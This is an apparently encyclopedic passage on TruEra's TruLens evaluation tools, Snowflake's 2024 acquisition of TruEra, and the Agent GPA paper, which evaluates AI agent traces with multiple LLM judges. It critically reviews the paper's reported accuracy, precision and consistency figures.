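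They also wanted monitoring to help developers find the cause of a problem. For a predictive model, an analyst could start with a fall in overall performance, narrow it to a time period, use a form of the Shapley value to find the feature responsible, and open a single record. For an LLM application, a low groundedness score came with the judge's reason, such as that it could not trace a statement to the retrieved text.

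According to Sen and Datta, the platform could monitor millions of predictions a minute. It sent incoming data down two paths, one that gave quick results on recent events and one that kept a complete record that could be corrected. The second path was necessary because the outcome a model predicts is often not known until later. A lender, for example, may not learn for months whether a borrower will repay. Sen and Datta credited the platform to TruEra's research, engineering and product teams.

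An update in early 2024 connected TruLens to the platform and replaced the two paths with a single stream. In the article announcing the update, Datta and a co-author wrote that TruLens downloads had risen eightfold between November 2023 and January 2024. They took this as a sign that companies were paying more attention to quality as they moved from prototypes to live applications. The article gives no totals, and download counts usually include repeat and automated installations, so the figure shows rising activity but not how many people used the tool.

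### Errors in LLM scoring

Sen and Datta noted that LLM applications are hard to evaluate because there is often no correct answer to compare with. An LLM judge doesn't need one, but its grades may be wrong. TruLens' *Feedback Functions* says that LLM-based evaluations can agree with people "at a very high rate". Later research found lower agreement on the kind of judgement needed to assess groundedness.

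*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors at judging whether source documents supported the statements in an answer. Their grades matched exactly in 56 per cent of cases when people worked from scratch, and in 72 per cent when they edited GPT-4o's grades. Some of that increase may have come from people accepting grades they would not have chosen themselves. Another person who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Snowflake, which by then owned TruEra, helped fund the research.

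Newer models can still disagree with people about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge and human raters scored a university chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their average groundedness scores were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness. The study covered a single chatbot running on a small model, but it suggests that dashboards displaying averages can mislead, because a judge can get the average right while marking down the wrong answers.

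Judges also miss known errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested GPT, Grok and Gemini models as judges of answers that had picked up a planted error, and reports that they failed to flag it in 187 of 1,212 verdicts, or about 15 per cent. Using a different company's model as the judge made little difference to overall accuracy.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) offers some support for TruLens' design, which always gives the judge the retrieved text. In the study, a Gemini judge found 514 of 562 errors marked by people when it had the source document, and 366 when it didn't. That advantage appeared only when the researchers used a lenient rule for matching the errors the judge reported to the marked ones.

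The TruLens team has addressed these doubts in *Evaluation Benchmarks*, which examines how trustworthy the scores are and acknowledges that they can change with the wording of the prompt, or even between identical runs. On a set of summaries rated by people, GPT-4o's groundedness scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Mixtral 8x7B, the average difference was 0.34, so a developer who switches to a cheaper judge could get much less accurate scores from the same feedback function.

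After the sale, the team at Snowflake tested improved instructions for all three judges, again with GPT-4o. On 11,000 examples, people agreed with 78 per cent of the groundedness judge's decisions that a statement had support. Snowflake describes the judge's overall agreement with people, a kappa of 0.54, as further evidence that it is trustworthy, although a smaller specialised model had a slightly higher kappa.

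The context-relevance judge selected 87 per cent of the passages that people considered relevant, but only 51 per cent of its selections were relevant by their standard. In that test, a filter like TruBot's would have kept most of the relevant passages and almost as many irrelevant ones.

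## The Snowflake acquisition and work on evaluating AI agents, since 2024

On 22 May 2024 Snowflake, which sells a cloud service for storing and analysing company data, said in its quarterly results that it intended to "acquire certain technology assets and hire key employees" from TruEra, which describes a purchase of assets rather than of the whole company. Snowflake had signed a definitive agreement for TruEra's AI observability platform, and it named Sen, Datta and Uppington among the people who would join. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake ups its revenue forecast and buys AI observability firm TruEra* (2024) reported that 37 employees would move, including the three founders.

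Snowflake already had products for building LLM applications and predictive models, and TruEra's platform could test and monitor what customers built with them. SiliconANGLE saw the purchase mainly as an attempt to catch up with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already offered such tools. In a statement that Sen signed as chief technology officer, TruEra's founders instead said that their customers wanted new technology as part of a complete product that was easy to deploy, and that Snowflake could supply this to nearly 10,000 companies. VentureBeat's *Snowflake acquires TruEra to deliver LLM observability inside data cloud* noted that it was still unclear how Snowflake would fit the platform into its own products.

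Neither company disclosed the price. The note on business combinations in Snowflake's annual report for the year to 31 January 2025 does not mention TruEra, so it gives no closing date either. The note does include two unnamed private companies that Snowflake bought for a total of $19.2 million in cash. If TruEra was one of them, Snowflake paid far less than the $45 million or more that investors had put into it. But TruEra may not have been one of them, because the note describes acquisitions of companies and Snowflake had described the TruEra deal as a purchase of assets.

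### TruLens under Snowflake

The announcement named TruEra's commercial platform but not TruLens. SiliconANGLE, citing InfoWorld, reported that the deal probably did not include TruLens. Because TruLens was open source, developers could have kept using the existing code, but they would have needed someone to maintain it.

Within weeks of the acquisition, Snowflake wrote in a post that it had committed to keeping TruLens open source and would go on improving it for all users, "whether on Snowflake or not". By then the TruLens developers had made the groundedness checks run in parallel, added a filter for irrelevant retrieved passages, and made the dashboard's database queries 4 to 32 times faster in their own benchmarks. The dashboard already ran on Streamlit, a tool for building data applications that Snowflake had bought in 2022 for $650.8 million.

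According to the post, a developer could also use two lines of code to make TruLens' feedback functions call Snowflake's Arctic model through Cortex, the company's paid, managed AI service. Snowflake earns most of its product revenue from the computing, storage and data transfer that customers use (Snowflake, 2024), so a free evaluation tool can bring in money when the evaluations run on its platform.

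### Sen's role at Snowflake

Snowflake has two author pages for Sen, with different job titles. In late July 2026, the page that spells the name "Shayek" listed Sen as a Senior Engineering Manager and described the work as building trusted and reliable AI systems. Earlier that month, the other page listed Sen as a software engineer. The first page is probably the better guide because it is more specific and also mentions TruEra and the Carnegie Mellon doctorate. Neither page gives a start date for the job.

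The second page lists two articles, one on each of Sen's main subjects. *Machine Learning Models Require the Right Explanation Framework — and It's Easy to Get Wrong*, the earlier one, which Sen wrote with Datta and a third author, appeared on 23 January 2025. The warning in the title recalls the sports-car example from Sen's doctoral research, in which the most influential unit depended on the question the researchers asked. A correctly calculated explanation can still mislead someone who had a different question in mind.

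The other article, from 4 November 2025, introduced Agent GPA, a method for evaluating AI agents.

### Why agents need different tests

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and calling tools such as a search engine or a database. The three scores TruEra had developed for retrieval-augmented generation suit an application that searches once and then answers, but an agent may write a plan, run a dozen searches, hand part of the work to another agent and revise the plan when something fails. The step-by-step record of what an agent did is called a trace.

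Checking only an agent's final answer requires a correct answer to compare it with, and a wrong answer does not show which step caused the error. This check can also miss an invalid action when the final answer is correct. Some tools instead compare the agent's actions with an expected sequence, but this penalises an agent that finds another valid route.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several LLM judges, each of which checks the whole trace for one kind of failure. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action. The paper, posted in October 2025 and later revised, has eight authors: Allison Sihan Jia, Daniel Huang, Nikhil Vytla, Seung Won Wilson Yoo, Nirvika Choudhury, Shayak Sen, John C. Mitchell and Anupam Datta. All list Snowflake as an affiliation except Choudhury, who was at a high school in California. Mitchell is also at Stanford University.

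The framework has seven measures:

| Measure | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Goal fulfilment | Whether the result gives the user what they asked for |
| Plan quality | Whether the plan is a good way to reach the goal |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent chose the right tool for each subtask |
| Plan adherence | Whether the agent did what it had planned |
| Tool calling | Whether each call was valid and the agent read the output correctly |
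| Logical consistency | Whether each step follows from what came before |
| Execution efficiency | Whether the agent avoided repeated or unnecessary steps |

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Leeds to Rome with one suitcase. The agent plans to look up one airline's fares and pick the lowest, then does exactly that, so it gets full marks for plan adherence. But the plan ignores other airlines and the baggage fee, so the agent scores badly on plan quality and probably on goal fulfilment.

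A developer who saw only the adherence score would think nothing was wrong, and one who saw only the wrong answer would not know whether to fix the planning or the execution. If the agent had made a good plan but not checked the baggage fee, plan quality would be high and adherence low, and the developer would need to look at the execution instead.

### How the judges work

Many traces are too long for an LLM to read at once, so the researchers first remove repeated messages. Each judge receives a two-part prompt. One part defines the measure and is the same for every agent. The other describes the particular agent, gives one or two examples that people have marked, and specifies the reply format. The judge returns a score from 0 to 3 with its reasons and is supposed to cite the step where each error occurred.

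Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model since surpassed by newer ones. The main test used TRAIL, a public collection of 148 traces in which experts had marked errors. Of these, 117 came from agents working on GAIA, a set of difficult questions that require web browsing and other tools. In these traces, a manager agent planned the work and delegated searches to a second agent.

The researchers used 58 of the GAIA traces to develop the judges and kept 59, containing 281 marked errors, for testing. Two people assigned each error to one or more of the measures, and a third checked their work. All 570 errors in the two halves fit at least one measure, but this is weak evidence for the framework because a category as broad as "each step follows from what came before" can cover almost any mistake.

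### Errors found and located

The baseline was TRAIL's own single judge, which looks for every kind of error at once. The researchers ran it in its original form and again with a description of how the agents were organised. People then checked whether each judge had found the marked errors and cited the right step.

| Judge | Errors found, of 281 | Errors located, of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 151 | 87 |
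| Single judge with description of the agents | 154 | 138 |
| GPA judges together | 267 | 241 |

The GPA judges found 95 per cent of the errors and located 86 per cent, while the better single judge found 55 per cent and located 49 per cent. The GPA judges found all 129 errors that the TRAIL experts had rated as high-impact. The gap was widest for low-impact errors, of which the GPA judges found 81 per cent and the single judges at most 30 per cent.

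Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to splitting the work between specialised judges. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate this effect, because the GPA judges also had several chances to catch each error and their prompts contained marked examples that the single judge did not get. In a separate test, adding custom instructions to the general definition raised the share of its target errors that the logical-consistency judge found from 58 to 84 per cent. A fairer comparison would have used a single judge with the same examples, run six times with its findings pooled.

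The results also depended on who checked them. For later experiments, the researchers replaced the human checkers with another LLM, which compared the judges' findings with the marked errors. With the same prompt, the tool-calling judge's success rate was 97 per cent when people checked its findings and 79 per cent when the LLM did. Jia and colleagues describe the LLM as stricter but generally in line with people. The 18-point gap suggests that the headline figure of 95 per cent partly reflects how generously the checkers interpreted a match.

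The individual judges varied considerably. These results don't include goal fulfilment, the measure closest to what a user cares about, which Jia and colleagues list among those that need more work. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's flags that the researchers counted as correct.

| Judge | Marked errors of its kind | Found | Located | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 140 | 83% | 72% | 76% |
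| Tool calling | 128 | 97% | 41% | 88% |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93% | 83% | 76% |
| Tool selection | 104 | 97% | 64% | 65% |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89% | 86% | 52% |
| Plan quality | 14 | 71% | 57% | 37% |

The tool-calling judge nearly always detected when something had gone wrong with a tool, but it failed to cite the right step more than half the time. Another judge often cited that step, since an error could belong to several categories. The plan-quality figures rest on only 14 errors and could easily change with a different set of traces.

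### False alarms

At a precision of 37 per cent, most of the errors the judges reported were counted as false alarms. Jia and colleagues argue that true precision is probably higher than the reported figures, because some of these supposed false alarms were genuine errors that the TRAIL experts had missed.

Their published numbers do not fit that explanation. The tool-calling judge, for example, caught 124 of the 128 errors of its kind. Its precision of 88 per cent means that it also made about 17 incorrect flags, for a total of about 21 mistakes. That matches the paper's overall accuracy figure of 92.5 per cent if the judge was scored on 281 cases, which is the number of marked errors. The same calculation works for the other five judges.

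The "false alarms" in the table therefore seem to be errors the experts had marked, which a judge reported even though they belonged to a different category. They matter less to a developer than they appear to in the table, because the agent did make a mistake. But a flag on a step where the experts had marked nothing would be left out of the calculation, so the precision figures do not show how often the judges flag steps that were fine.

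That rate could decide whether the tool is useful. Judges that flagged every step of every trace would find and locate all 281 errors, but a developer would learn nothing from them. Using six judges also gives each harmless step six chances to be flagged. The single judge found fewer errors, but it may also have raised fewer false alarms, since the paper has no comparable figure for it.

### Agreement with people and between runs

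The researchers also compared the judges' scores with those that one person had given each trace and a second person had checked. They merged the two middle scores, 1 and 2, after noticing that many disagreements were between them. On the resulting three-point scale, the judges matched the human score 73 per cent of the time on average. The logical consistency judge matched most often, at 88 per cent. The execution efficiency judge matched in only 36 per cent of traces, possibly because it marked agents down for errors that had little to do with efficiency. Before the two scores were merged, though, 95 per cent of its scores were within one point of the person's.

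The researchers ran each judge five times and measured how consistent its scores were with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.63 for plan quality to 0.93 for execution efficiency. The execution efficiency judge was the most consistent but matched people's scores least often, so developers cannot assume that consistent scores are correct.

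To make the plan-quality judge more consistent, they then used OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that do best on a chosen measure, in this case low variation between runs. The new prompts had more detailed scoring rules, and alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81. A judge that gave every trace the same score would show no variation, so this method needs a separate check on accuracy.

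### Coding agents and Snowflake's own agent

Writing custom instructions for every new agent takes time, so the researchers tried to automate it with GEPA, a program that improves prompts by testing and revising them. On the GAIA traces, its prompts matched or beat the handwritten ones for all six judges. The plan-quality judge improved most, finding 76 per cent of errors, up from 52, as measured by the stricter LLM checker.

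The harder test used the other 31 TRAIL traces, from an agent fixing software bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. This agent did not write out a plan, so the researchers used only the judges for logical consistency, execution efficiency and tool calling. With GEPA's prompts, the logical-consistency judge found 83 per cent of the errors in its category, up from 50 per cent with the general definition. The tool-calling judge's share rose from 71 to 85 per cent, whereas handwritten instructions had lowered it to 56 per cent.

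These results support the claim that the method can be adapted to a different kind of agent without someone rewriting the prompts by hand, but they come from just 16 test traces of one coding agent. GEPA also needs examples with known errors to learn from, so a company with a new agent would still have to pay people to mark some of its traces. The optimised tool-calling judge was less consistent than the handwritten version, with an alpha of 0.54 against 0.83. A further round with OpenEvolve raised it to 0.74.

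The last test used two judges on 17 traces from Snowflake Intelligence, a commercial agent that answers questions about a company's data by writing database queries. The logical-consistency judge agreed with people on 13 traces and the execution-efficiency judge on 15, which gives the 82 per cent average that the paper reports. With so few traces, a different verdict on one would change a judge's score by six percentage points.

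Jia and colleagues say that the judges revealed recurring faults in the agent's design and that Snowflake's developers later adopted several of the recommended changes. This is the paper's most practical evidence, since the method is meant to find faults that developers can fix, but it does not include measurements of the agent before and after the changes.

Snowflake sells both the agent and tools for evaluating agents, and it employs most of the researchers, so it has an interest in a good result. The TRAIL tests are more persuasive than the internal one because people outside the project chose the traces and marked the errors. Jia and colleagues included their prompts in the paper and said they were releasing their code and planned to release their annotated GAIA traces. With these, other researchers can repeat the GAIA tests and count the false alarms, which the paper doesn't report,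 but the 17 traces from Snowflake Intelligence are private.
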